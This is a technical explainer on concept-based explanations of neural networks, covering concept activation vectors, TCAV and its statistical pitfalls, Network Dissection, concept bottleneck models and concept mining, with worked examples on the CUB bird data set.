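# Concept-based explanations of neural networks

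## What a concept is inside a neural network, and which method to choose

Concept-based explanations describe what a neural network does in terms of properties people can recognise and name, such as "striped", "black wings" or "close to a cyclist". They are part of explainable AI, which tries to make trained models understandable to the people who build, check and use them. The more common methods in that field explain a prediction by scoring the raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph. A single pixel means little to people, but a bird-watcher can check and dispute a claim about wing colour.

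Researchers can explain a neural network through concepts in three ways, all of which use the same simple geometry. They can test a trained network for a named concept, search its internal numbers for recurring patterns and name them afterwards, or build a network that has to predict named concepts before it predicts anything else.

### Activations, directions and gradients

An image classifier is a chain of layers. The first layer takes in pixel values, and each later layer combines the numbers from the layer before it using weights learned in training. The last layer produces one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

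The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations. A layer with $m$ neurons produces $m$ numbers, which are also the coordinates of a point in an $m$-dimensional space, so every photograph becomes a point at every layer. (In the convolutional networks common in image work, a layer's output is a grid of width $w$, height $h$ and $c$ channels. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, simply flatten it into a list of $w \times h \times c$ numbers.)

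A direction in this space is also a list of $m$ numbers, usually scaled to length 1. A point's reading along a direction is how far the point lies along it. We compute the reading with the dot product, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In a toy layer with two neurons, the direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ might stand for "black wings". A photograph with activations $(5, 0)$ then has a reading of $0.6 \cdot 5 + 0.8 \cdot 0 = 3$. A photograph with activations $(3, 4)$ is equally far from the origin but has a higher reading of $1.8 + 3.2 = 5$.

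A single neuron is the special case where the direction runs along one axis. Some methods look for concepts neuron by neuron, but *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes work in which a weighted combination of units represented a concept better than any single unit did. This is a reason to consider directions in general. Using directions still assumes that a concept has one, but its examples could occupy a curved region or several separate clusters.

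The dot product gives a reading of what is in the layer. To find out what the rest of the network does with it, one needs the gradient. The gradient of a class score is again a list of $m$ numbers, each giving the rate at which the score changes when one activation rises slightly and the others stay put. Its dot product with $v$ gives the rate at which the score changes when the whole point moves along $v$:

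$$S = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of activations for the input $x$, and $h_k$ is the function that turns those activations into the score for class $k$.

Suppose that at the point $(3, 4)$ the gradient for "red-winged blackbird" is $(2, -1)$. Then $S = 1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, and a step of 0.1 towards "black wings" raises the blackbird score by about 0.04. If the gradient for "cardinal" is $(1, -2)$, then $S = -1$ and the same step lowers the cardinal score by about 0.1. Li points out in *Detecting Concepts* that the sign of $S$ depends only on the angle between the gradient and the direction. It is positive below 90 degrees and negative above. At 90 degrees the score doesn't respond to the step. For example, a species with gradient $(4, -3)$ has $S = 2.4 - 2.4 = 0$, although the photograph's reading on "black wings" is still 5.

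### What a heat map leaves out

The most familiar explanation of an image classifier is a heat map (also "saliency map" or "attribution map"), which colours each pixel by its importance to the prediction. The simplest version uses the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels instead of the activations.

A heat map shows which parts of an image mattered to a network's output, but the viewer has to work out what the network recognised there. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the example of a photograph that a network classifies as a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The map highlights the head, mainly the black eye and a red stripe. It doesn't show whether the stripe's colour, its shape or both mattered, or how much the head counted compared with the dotted feathers.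 The maps for other birds almost always highlight the head or upper body too. A map also covers only one picture. Kim and colleagues give the example of two cat pictures where the ears are brighter in one map than in the other, which leaves unclear how much ears matter for "cat" in general.

A worse problem is that some methods produce similar maps for a trained network and for one with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues found this in 2018, as *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) recounts.

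Kim and colleagues tested whether people can tell from heat maps what a network relies on. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed in each picture, and varied how often the caption was correct. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to estimate whether each one relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty online workers studied heat maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Their ratings were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

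Achtibat and colleagues ran an easier test. One of their two classifiers had learned to rely on a thick black border around the image, and non-experts had to use an explanation to judge whether the border had affected the prediction. Because the border occupies a separate part of the image, knowing which part affected the prediction should be nearly enough to answer.

| Explanation shown | Correctly said the border mattered | Correctly said it did not |
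|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients (heat map) | 53.7% | 49.7% |
| Grad-CAM (heat map) | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Concept Relevance Propagation (heat maps per concept, with example images) | 89.1% | 72.6% |

The last row is the researchers' own method, and participants knew which artefact to look for, so it is unclear how far the advantage extends to flaws nobody has pointed out. Participants given Integrated Gradients maps did worst but reported the highest confidence, about 77%.

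Heat maps are still useful for some tasks. In a large human experiment reported in *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2025), they helped people detect a model's bias and learn a strategy that was new to them, but they didn't help people understand the cases in which a model fails. Fel's hypothesis is that heat maps show which parts of an image matter to the model but not what the model detects there. The obvious alternative, that the maps were too complicated to read, explained little of the result.

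### Three routes to a concept, on one set of birds

A concept is a property that people can recognise and name, and that a network may represent internally. The literature uses the term more loosely. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) also counts clusters of similar samples that a network has formed, typical training examples or parts of them, and phrases from a text description of a class. These are better thought of as candidate concepts. A cluster becomes a concept in the narrower sense once somebody finds a name that fits it.

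The usual test bed is CUB, a data set described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011). It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from the photo site Flickr, around 60 for most species. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, marked 15 body parts and answered 28 questions about each bird. Their answers give 312 yes-or-no attributes, mostly for the colour, pattern or shape of a body part, including 15 for belly colour.

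An ornithologist might suspect that a classifier that names the species in CUB photographs relies on black wings. To test this, she can collect photographs of birds with and without black wings, run both sets through the trained network, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets of activations apart. If the probe is linear, the direction perpendicular to its boundary is the concept activation vector (CAV) for "black wings". TCAV then uses gradients to check whether species scores change along this direction.

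An analyst without a specific concept to test can mine the same network for concepts instead. An algorithm searches the activations for groups or directions that recur across many photographs, and the analyst looks at the photographs behind each one and tries to name it, though some will have no good name. One might be dark wings, and another might be the water behind a gull, which testing for CUB's attributes would not have found.

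The remaining option is to train a new model, called a concept bottleneck model (CBM). Its first part, the concept encoder, predicts concepts such as wing colour and beak shape from the photograph. Its second part, the label predictor, predicts the species from those concepts. A birder who notices that the model predicted "brown wings" for a black-winged bird can overwrite the value and see whether the predicted species changes.

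The way CUB was labelled affects almost every result on it. Each attribute label comes from one worker with no birding expertise, and where one worker put "red belly" another put "rufous". Koh and colleagues, who introduced the CBM in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), reduced this noise by taking a majority vote within each species and giving the result to every training photograph of that species. They then kept the attributes that hold for at least 10 species, which left 112. Sharing labels across a species is mostly harmless, but some species differ by sex or age. Female red-winged blackbirds are streaky brown, so if the vote goes to "black", their labels are wrong. And because the species determines all 112 labels, a network could recognise a blackbird by its beak and predict its wing colour without using any information from the wing.

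The species labels also contain errors. *Automated dataset generation for image recognition using the example of taxonomy* (2018) quotes the team behind NABirds, a later bird data set, as putting the error rate in data sets like CUB at over 4%. Caltech also warns on CUB's web page that its images overlap with ImageNet, the large photo collection used for the initial training of many image networks, so a network may already have been trained on some of the test images.

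Using attributes for recognition was already popular when CUB came out in 2011. The current line of work starts with Kim and colleagues' CAVs in 2017. Ghorbani and colleagues automated the search for concepts in 2019, and the CBM followed in 2020. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes later work, which mostly tried to avoid the need for hand-made labels. From 2023, researchers built bottlenecks on top of CAVs and had language models propose the concepts. The paper itself builds a bottleneck from concepts extracted from a network.

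### Encoded or used, plausible or faithful

Suppose a probe reads "black wings" off the classifier's activations with high accuracy. This shows that the activations contain the information in a form a small classifier can extract, but not that the network uses it to identify birds. The network may have computed it as a step toward something else, or carried it over from the image, and later layers may never use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls such information "leftover". For the toy species with gradient $(4, -3)$, for example, the reading for black wings is high, but changing it slightly doesn't change the score.

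In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander and colleagues train a network to judge whether one sentence follows from another, freeze it, then train a probe on its representations to predict the tense of the main verb. If the probe succeeds, the network encodes tense. But the probe can't show whether the network's judgements rely on tense, because it was never part of the network.

High probe accuracy can be weak evidence that a network has learned a concept. For an attribute that holds for only 10 of the 200 species in CUB, a probe that always predicts "no" is right about 95% of the time. Poeta and colleagues report that linear probes on an ordinary network reach 91% concept accuracy on CUB, against 97% for a model trained to predict the concepts, and infer that the ordinary network has learned many of them. They may well be right, but the 91% is limited support without a baseline.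 The choice of layer also matters. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, colours were readable throughout the network, while objects and people became easier to read in later layers.

Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), make a related distinction between plausible explanations, which convince people, and faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. A text generator attached to the bird classifier and trained on birders' explanations will produce "a blackbird, because of the black wings" whether or not the wings affected the classification. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination where an explanation has legal consequences. An implausible explanation at least prompts somebody to check. Concepts increase this risk in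 one respect, because they are chosen to make sense to people and explanations built from them therefore tend to sound right. In the heat-map studies above, people's confidence did not indicate whether they had understood the model.

### Choosing a method

Poeta and colleagues begin choosing a method by asking whether the user can modify the model and whether labelled concepts exist. What follows expands slightly on these two questions.

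| What is at hand | May the model be retrained? | Method |
|---|---|---|
| A list of concepts, with labelled examples of each | No | Test with a probe or CAV |
| No list | No | Mine the activations, then name what turns up |
| A list, with concept labels on the training data | Yes | Train a CBM |
| A list, with labelled examples only in some other data set | Yes | Train the network first, then adapt a layer to represent the concepts |
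| No concept labels, perhaps no list | Yes | Have another model supply the concepts or labels, or mine them, then build a bottleneck |

If you have a list of concepts but no examples, you can usually still collect enough examples to test them. Kim and colleagues sometimes needed only 30 pictures per concept, which they took from an image search engine. Li recommends more than 50, and more still for abstract concepts such as "happiness". A bottleneck with hand-made labels takes far more work. CUB, for example, has 312 attributes for each of 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million labels.

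If two methods are feasible, the choice should depend on the purpose. Mining concepts from the network is the natural way to start understanding an unfamiliar model, because testing a list of concepts covers only those its author thought of. An audit usually has a definite question, such as whether the classifier relies on the water behind a gull. Testing for the named concept is better for that, provided the test also checks whether the network uses the concept. If the audit finds no problem, that result applies only to the concepts tested.

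A bottleneck has the clearest advantage for correcting a model in use, because it gives an expert a named value to change. It requires retraining, and the simpler designs often lose some accuracy. Someone who can't give up any accuracy is probably better off explaining the existing model, though its training doesn't guarantee that it uses the concepts in the explanation.

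## Testing a network for a concept you can name

An analyst can test whether stripes count towards a network's "zebra" score without retraining the network or seeing its training data. She needs pictures of striped things, pictures of other things, and access to the network's activations and gradients at one layer. TCAV, the method that Kim and colleagues built on CAVs, uses these to compute a number between 0 and 1. The calculation is short, and most problems come from choices the analyst makes beforehand, especially which pictures and which layer to use.

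### From example pictures to a direction

The analyst first collects positive examples, which are pictures that show the concept. They don't have to come from the training data or match any of the network's classes, so for "striped" she can use shirts, awnings and cloth. She should probably leave out zebras, because a direction learned from zebras might raise the zebra score regardless of how the network uses stripes. The negative examples are usually random pictures of the kind the network normally receives.

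She then picks a layer. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) favor layers near the end of the network, because earlier activations contain more information irrelevant to the prediction and later ones can represent more complex concepts. But they skip the last convolutional layer. In both of their networks, only linear operations follow it, so the gradient of a class score is the same for every picture. Every zebra picture then has the same sensitivity to stripes, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

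Next she runs both sets of pictures through the network up to the chosen layer and fits a linear classifier to the activations. The classifier learns a vector of weights $w$ and a number $b$, and predicts "striped" wherever $w \cdot a + b > 0$ for activations $a$. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side. The CAV is $w$ scaled to length 1.

One check is the classifier's accuracy on pictures it wasn't fitted to, for which Nicolson and colleagues mostly require at least 90%. High accuracy shows only that the layer encodes the concept, so researchers also use control tasks and causal tests. Another check is to sort new pictures by the cosine between their activations and the CAV. The cosine is the dot product of two directions of length 1, so it is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Kim and colleagues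 sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", and the top three were all pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties in the CEO pictures. Sorting is an easy way to discover that the classifier picked up something unintended from its examples.

### From a direction to a score

The sensitivity of a picture $x$ to a concept is the rate of change $S = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v$ defined earlier, with the CAV as the direction $v$. The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures with positive sensitivity. If class $k$ has $N_k$ pictures and $S$ is positive for $N_k^+$ of them,

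$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{N_k^+}{N_k}$$

Suppose five zebra pictures have sensitivities to "striped" of 0.4, 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.05. Four of the five are positive, so the score is 0.8. Only the signs count, so a sensitivity of 0.05 adds as much as one of 0.4. The "magnitude" version of the score in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) averages the sensitivities instead, which gives 0.13.

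A score of 0.8 means little by itself, because any direction produces a score, including a CAV trained to separate one batch of random pictures from another. If the five signs were fair coin tosses, a meaningless direction would score 0.8 or more about 19% of the time (6 cases out of 32). High scores for meaningless directions are likely to be even more common in real networks, because pictures of one class often have similar gradients, so a random direction can easily have positive sensitivity for nearly all of them. Adding more zebra pictures doesn't fix this.

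Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, against different random negatives. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs per concept and compare their scores with those of CAVs trained on random pictures only. As an illustration, suppose the 30 "striped" CAVs average 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and 30 random CAVs average 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.20. Welch's t-test divides the difference by its standard error:

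$$t = \frac{0.78 - 0.51}{\sqrt{0.08^2/30 + 0.20^2/30}} \approx 6.9$$

This is far above the value of about 2.7 needed for significance at the 1% level, the threshold they use. A score significantly below the random average would suggest that stripes lower the zebra score. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a high score for "dotted" on zebras at one layer failed the test.

The test is fairly easy to pass. All the runs share the same striped pictures, so a flaw in those pictures affects every run and the scores still agree. The analyst also chooses the number of runs, and with enough runs even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. She should look at the size of the difference as well as the p-value.

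The best evidence that TCAV works comes from the captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers that Kim and colleagues also used to test heat maps. The networks' accuracy without captions suggested that all four relied mainly on the picture for cabs, and the score for the picture concept was high in all four. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable, and the score rose too. These results are encouraging, but a picture and a printed word are much easier to separate than most pairs of concepts.

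On two widely used image classifiers, TCAV mostly confirmed expectations, such as the importance of red for fire engines. It also found "female" highly relevant to the class "apron". In a medical test, the network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. TCAV gave a high score at grade 1 to a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2, and the network did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor consulted for the study said she would like to tell the model to give those aneurysms less weight at grade 1. TCAV doesn't allow this, but CAVs can also serve as the concept layer of a bottleneck model, which does allow corrections.

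### Matching single units to image regions

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), published a few months before CAVs, looked for concepts in single units, meaning individual channels of a convolutional layer. Each unit applies the same small detector at every position, so its output is a coarse grid, or activation map, showing where in the picture it responds. The method needs pictures in which people have outlined every head, wheel or patch of grass.

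As Lee and colleagues describe the procedure, it runs each picture through the network, keeps the part of the unit's activation map above a threshold, and enlarges this part to the size of the picture. Call the resulting region $M(x)$ and the outlined region for concept $C$ $L_C(x)$. The match between them is the "intersection over union" across the whole data set:

$$\text{IoU}(C) = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap L_C(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup L_C(x)|}$$

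If a unit's active regions and the outlined heads share 3,000 pixels and together cover 50,000, the IoU is 0.06. With the usual threshold of 0.04, this is enough to label the unit "head", even though 94% of the combined area belongs to only one of the two. The label therefore means that the unit responds to heads more than to the other concepts on the list, but the unit may still be a poor head detector and may not affect any prediction.

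The method covers every unit at once and, unlike TCAV, localises the concept. A follow-up paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports that single units are significantly more interpretable than one would expect if the network's axes were arbitrary directions in activation space. Still, one unit often matches a concept only loosely. Lee and colleagues describe an extension that labels units with logical combinations, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", and reaches a higher IoU.

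Another option is to combine several units for one concept. *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) compared such combinations with the best single units found by two successors of Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect and WWW. It measured the share of a map's total activation that fell inside the outlined concept. On a ResNet-50, the combinations averaged 15.4%, against 14.6% for CLIP-Dissect and 11.7% for WWW. They were better than CLIP-Dissect for objects (23.3% against 19.7%) but worse for materials (14.7% against 17.0%). On the smaller ResNet-18, their average lead was larger, with 15.2% against 11.4% for CLIP-Dissect and 10.0% for WWW. Combining units helps, but only modestly, and all these figures are low.

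### Normals, means and regions

The main alternative to using a classifier's normal as the CAV is the difference of means, which is the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative examples. The two vectors can point in quite different directions, as a toy layer with two neurons shows.

Suppose stripes raise the first neuron's activation by 1, and the brightness of the picture raises both neurons' activations by the same amount. The classifier can best detect stripes by subtracting the second activation from the first, which cancels the brightness, so its normal is about $(0.71, -0.71)$. But adding stripes to a picture changes only the first neuron's activation. If both sets of pictures are equally bright on average, the difference of means is $(1, 0)$, which matches the change that stripes cause.

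Suppose a class "night scene" has the gradient $(0, -1)$, so that its score falls as the second neuron's activation rises, and stripes have no effect on it. The difference of means correctly gives a sensitivity of 0, while the normal gives 0.71, as if stripes were evidence of night. However, the difference of means gives the wrong sensitivity if the striped pictures happen to be brighter. If they are brighter by 1 on average, it becomes $(2, 1)$ before scaling and stripes appear to count against night, while the normal doesn't change.

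The normal is therefore the better detector. The difference of means is better for measuring the effect on a class, as long as the two sets differ only in the concept, which a careful analyst will try to ensure.

FastCAV, which Schmalwasser and colleagues introduced in 2025, skips fitting a classifier too. It subtracts the mean of all examples from the mean of the positive ones. With $n_1$ negative examples with mean $\mu_1$ and $n_2$ positive ones with mean $\mu_2$, a little algebra gives

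$$\mu_2 - \frac{n_1\mu_1 + n_2\mu_2}{n_1+n_2} = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}(\mu_2 - \mu_1)$$

This is the difference of means multiplied by a positive number, so FastCAV has the same direction and therefore the same TCAV scores. Its main advantage over the classifier's normal is speed.

Lee and colleagues also mention work on abusive-language classifiers that averages only the positive examples, so the choice of random negatives can't affect the result. But this average also includes whatever all inputs have in common.

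Crabbé and van der Schaar's concept activation regions (2022) represent a concept as a region of activation space instead of a direction. This makes sense if the examples form several clusters, as when a network handles the stripes of animals and of shirts separately. A region has no single direction to take the gradient's dot product with, so the sensitivity needs a different definition. If a linear classifier already separates the examples well, a region is probably not worth the extra complexity.

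### Replacing yes-or-no votes with soft ones

Counting signs has a statistical flaw that more data can't always fix. A CAV is estimated from a limited number of pictures, so every sensitivity contains some error. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) consider a concept that has no effect on the class score. As the analyst adds example pictures, the estimated sensitivity gets closer to zero, but its sign is still equally likely to be positive or negative. Two analysts with equally large and good sets of pictures can therefore get different scores, and this is most likely for borderline concepts.

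The standard response is to average over several CAVs. But someone who splits 400 pictures into 5 batches of 80 gets 5 noisier CAVs, and the average score moves towards 0.5. Schnoor and colleagues instead fit one CAV to all the pictures and let each of the class's $m$ pictures cast a soft vote:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\left(\kappa \, \frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

$S_i$ is the sensitivity of picture $i$, and $\tau_i$ is its standard error, which is how much $S_i$ would typically vary with new example pictures. $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. It is 0.5 at zero and approaches 0 as $z$ falls and 1 as $z$ rises, and $\kappa$ sets how quickly.

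If the five zebras all have a standard error of 0.1 and $\kappa = 1$, their votes are 1.00, 0.84, 0.02, 1.00 and 0.69, and the soft score is 0.71 instead of 0.8. If a new batch of striped pictures changes the last sensitivity from 0.05 to −0.01, the ordinary score drops to 0.6, but the soft score only drops to 0.66.

With $\kappa = 1$, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior reason to favour either sign. With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the score has the same expected value as the average from $s$ batches, and its variance is no larger. With a very large $\kappa$, the score is effectively that of ordinary TCAV.

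Schnoor and colleagues tried this on CUB with ten attributes, ten species and 250 redraws of the example pictures per setting. Ordinary TCAV consistently varied most between redraws, and the version that matches the batch average varied least. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed. The soft score therefore helps little in finding which of several clearly different concepts matters most, but it makes the score of a borderline concept more reproducible. It can't correct a CAV that points the wrong way. Comparing birds with and without an attribute across all species sometimes gave considerably different results from comparing them within species, because the first comparison also picks up differences between the species.

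### Layers that disagree

The same concept has a different CAV in every layer, and the analyst would like them to be versions of one thing. Nicolson and colleagues make this precise. Let $f$ be the function that turns the activations $a$ of an earlier layer into those of a later one. CAVs $u$ and $v$ in the two layers are consistent if

$$f(a + u) = f(a) + v$$

for all inputs. In other words, a step along the first CAV has to have the same effect as a step along the second.

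Consistent CAVs are almost impossible in an ordinary network. Many networks replace negative values with zero between layers. If a neuron's value goes up by 2, the value after this operation rises by 2 from a starting point of 3, by 1 from −1, and not at all from −4. No fixed step $v$ can match all three. Nicolson and colleagues prove that consistent CAVs exist only if $f$ is the sum of a linear function and one that repeats with period $u$, a form one wouldn't expect in a trained network. They also searched a ResNet-50 for the direction in the later layer that best matched a "striped" CAV, and even the best direction they found left some error. Ordinary CAVs had a larger error than that direction but a smaller one than random directions.

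They then checked how much this matters for TCAV scores, partly on Elements, a synthetic data set they created. Each picture contains four simple objects that vary in colour, shape and texture, and the classes are combinations such as "striped triangles". For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, although classifiers could identify shapes from every tested layer with over 93% accuracy. In the ResNet-50, stripes seemed to favour "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer, but earlier layers showed no such sensitivity.

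To see how common this is, they scored the agreement between layers from 0 (half the layers are above the random average and half below) to 1 (all are on the same side).

| | Elements | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Concept–class pairs with agreement of 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Concept–class pairs with agreement of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |

With four layers, an agreement of 0.5 means that three are on one side and one on the other. So the layers usually agree, but an analyst who looks at only one has a fair chance of reporting a result that another layer would contradict. The remedy is to compute CAVs for several layers and call the result inconclusive if the layers disagree.

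### Directions that carry more than their label

A CAV is named after the set of pictures used to produce it, but its direction may also represent other things. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of the Elements dataset. In the first, colour and shape were independent, and the cosine similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. In the second, only triangles could be red, and the similarity was slightly positive. In the third, every triangle was red and nothing else was, and the two CAVs were almost the same.

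The weak association in the second version was enough to distort TCAV. For the class "striped triangles", TCAV gave "red" a high score, as it did "striped" and "triangle", although colour has nothing to do with the class. The network recognised all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, and Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it is unlikely to have used colour. The test result shows that the network didn't need red, but red might still have slightly raised the network's score for the class, since red always meant a triangle in that data set.

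Concepts that exclude each other cause the opposite problem. An object in Elements has only one colour, and the CAVs for different colours often had negative cosines. The CAV for "red" therefore also points away from "blue" and "green", and a high score for red could arise because blue lowers the network's output for the class.

Their remedy is to compute the cosine similarity between each pair of CAVs and compare the results with what is already known about the concepts. For similar concepts, Kim and colleagues also suggest relative CAVs, which use other concepts as the negative examples, such as training a CAV for stripes against images of dots and mesh. If two concepts always occurred together in training, as in the third version of Elements, the network may never have learned to separate them, in which case changing the examples won't separate them either.

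The choice of negatives was decisive in a case study on skin cancer. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma and tested it for clinical concepts such as regular and irregular streaks. With random pictures as negatives, the classifiers behind the CAVs were only 50–65% accurate. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the negatives were pictures experts had labelled as lacking the feature. The resulting TCAV scores looked good because many agreed across layers and the irregular features counted towards "malignant", as a dermatologist would expect.

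The cosines between the CAVs gave reason to doubt these results. "Regular vascular structures" had a zero or negative cosine with every concept except its opposite, "irregular vascular structures", with which it had a cosine of 0.11. This is probably because both CAVs used the same negatives, pictures without such structures, so both partly represented "has vascular structures". Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs gave meaningful scores. Without the cosines, a researcher could easily have published the plausible result. A relative CAV, trained on regular against irregular examples, would at least test the intended distinction.

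A CAV can also depend on where in the picture the concept appears. Flattening a convolutional layer gives every grid position its own weights, so if the stripes in the example pictures are always on the left, the CAV means "stripes on the left". To detect this, Nicolson and colleagues reshape the CAV back into the layer's grid and compute the length of the weight vector at each position. If the lengths are roughly equal, the position doesn't matter.

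In the melanoma study, the maps for the clinical concepts were brightest in the centre, where the lesions are. The map for "dark borders", one of the photographic artefacts also tested, was bright only at the top. Retraining the CAV with randomly flipped pictures improved its accuracy and gave significant scores at more layers, but the map stayed almost as lopsided. A CAV's sensitivity to location can also be useful. On a version of Elements with classes such as "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes on the left had high scores, while those for stripes on the right often had scores indistinguishable from chance. This correctly showed that the network's predictions depended on position.

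### Two photo collections, two explanations

Analysts often take their examples from a "probe" data set, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled the concepts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, used two such collections, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain one network that assigns photographs to 365 kinds of scene. For each scene, they fitted a simple formula that predicts the network's output from the labelled concepts, and they compared the concepts with the largest weights between the two collections.

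| Scene | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | mic, book, paper |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

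Both columns describe the same network. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal photographs but only 0.5% of the ADE20k photographs, which may be why dogs are linked to cornfields only in Pascal.

The choice of image collection also affected Network Dissection's labels. Of 123 units, 60 received very different labels from the two collections. One was labeled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. Some units may respond to several things, but the score for the other collection's label was usually below the 0.04 threshold.

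The TCAV experiment used CAVs for 32 concepts, trained separately on each of the two collections. The classifiers detected their concepts well, but the average cosine between the two CAVs for a concept was only about 0.08. This is not much better than chance, since two random directions in a 500-dimensional space typically have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. The low cosine may exaggerate the problem, because a classifier's normal also depends on everything it has to cancel out, as the toy layer above shows. Two collections with different backgrounds can therefore lead to different normals for the same concept. The disagreement still matters for TCAV, because its score depends on the direction itself.

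Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe data set that resembles the network's training data. Repeating the analysis with a second one takes little effort and shows how much the result depends on the first.

### Concepts that are hard to detect, and too many to read

An explanation that a network recognises a bathroom by its toilet and bathtub suggests that the network detects those objects first. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether this is realistic by training linear classifiers to detect the concepts from a standard network's activations. They compared the results with how well scene networks recognise scenes, adjusting for how common each concept or scene is. Concepts were generally much harder to detect than scenes. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to detect than a bathroom. The concepts in CUB were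 also harder to detect than the bird species.

They argue that an explanation can only be correct if its concepts are easy to learn, and they advise leaving out the others.

The finding is a good reason for suspicion, but the rule seems too strict, because a network could combine many unreliable cues. If five independent detectors are each right 75% of the time, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the scene network was trained specifically on scenes, while the concept classifiers used features from a network trained on ImageNet.

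An explanation can also be too long to use. One "bedroom" prediction in the same paper is explained by 37 weighted concepts, from bed (+4.2) down to flower (−0.1). Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 online workers to find the listed concepts in pictures. The workers found 71.7% of the concepts when the list had 8 and 56.8% when it had 32, and most preferred a limit of 32 or fewer. Even with 8 concepts, participants predicted the network's output correctly 64.8% of the time, against 60.0% for people who saw example pictures instead, a small gap compared with the differences between participants.

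Long lists of concepts also lead to false positives in significance tests. Broden, the most common probe data set, has labels for over 1,190 concepts. An analyst who tests them all on one class at the 1% level should expect about 12 to pass by chance. She can avoid this by choosing a few concepts in advance or using a stricter threshold.

### Deliberate manipulation

Someone may also deliberately manipulate an explanation to make it wrong. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* presents adversarial attacks of this kind on concept-based tools. As the title indicates, an attack can aim to make an irrelevant concept look important to a class.

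The example pictures are a weak point because they alone determine the direction of the CAV in a given network. The significance test offers little protection, since it redraws the negative examples but keeps the same positive ones. If someone tampered with the positive examples, every run would produce the same wrong score, and the result would pass the test.

TCAV might also help to detect attacks on the network itself. Kim and colleagues altered pictures so that a network classified them as zebras, and the TCAV scores of these pictures were distributed differently from those of real zebras. They don't claim that this is enough for a defence. A sensible precaution against tampering with the explanation is for the auditor to collect her own examples from a source the model's owner doesn't control, and to publish them so that others can repeat the test.

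## Finding and naming concepts nobody specified

Concept mining finds recurring directions in a network's activations and then names them, and either step can fail even when the other succeeds. A direction may strongly influence the network's computation but have no good name, or it may have a name that is convincing but inaccurate.

### One factorisation, different constraints

Take the activations of $n$ inputs at a layer with $p$ neurons and stack them into a matrix $A$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that the main mining methods all look for two matrices whose product comes close to $A$:

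$$A \approx UW$$

Each of the $k$ rows of $W$ is a direction in activation space, and together they form the "dictionary". Each row of $U$ gives the strengths of those $k$ directions in one input. A layer with three neurons and four photographs is enough to show the idea:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&2\\0&3&0\\4&0&4\\2&3&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\\4&0\\2&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

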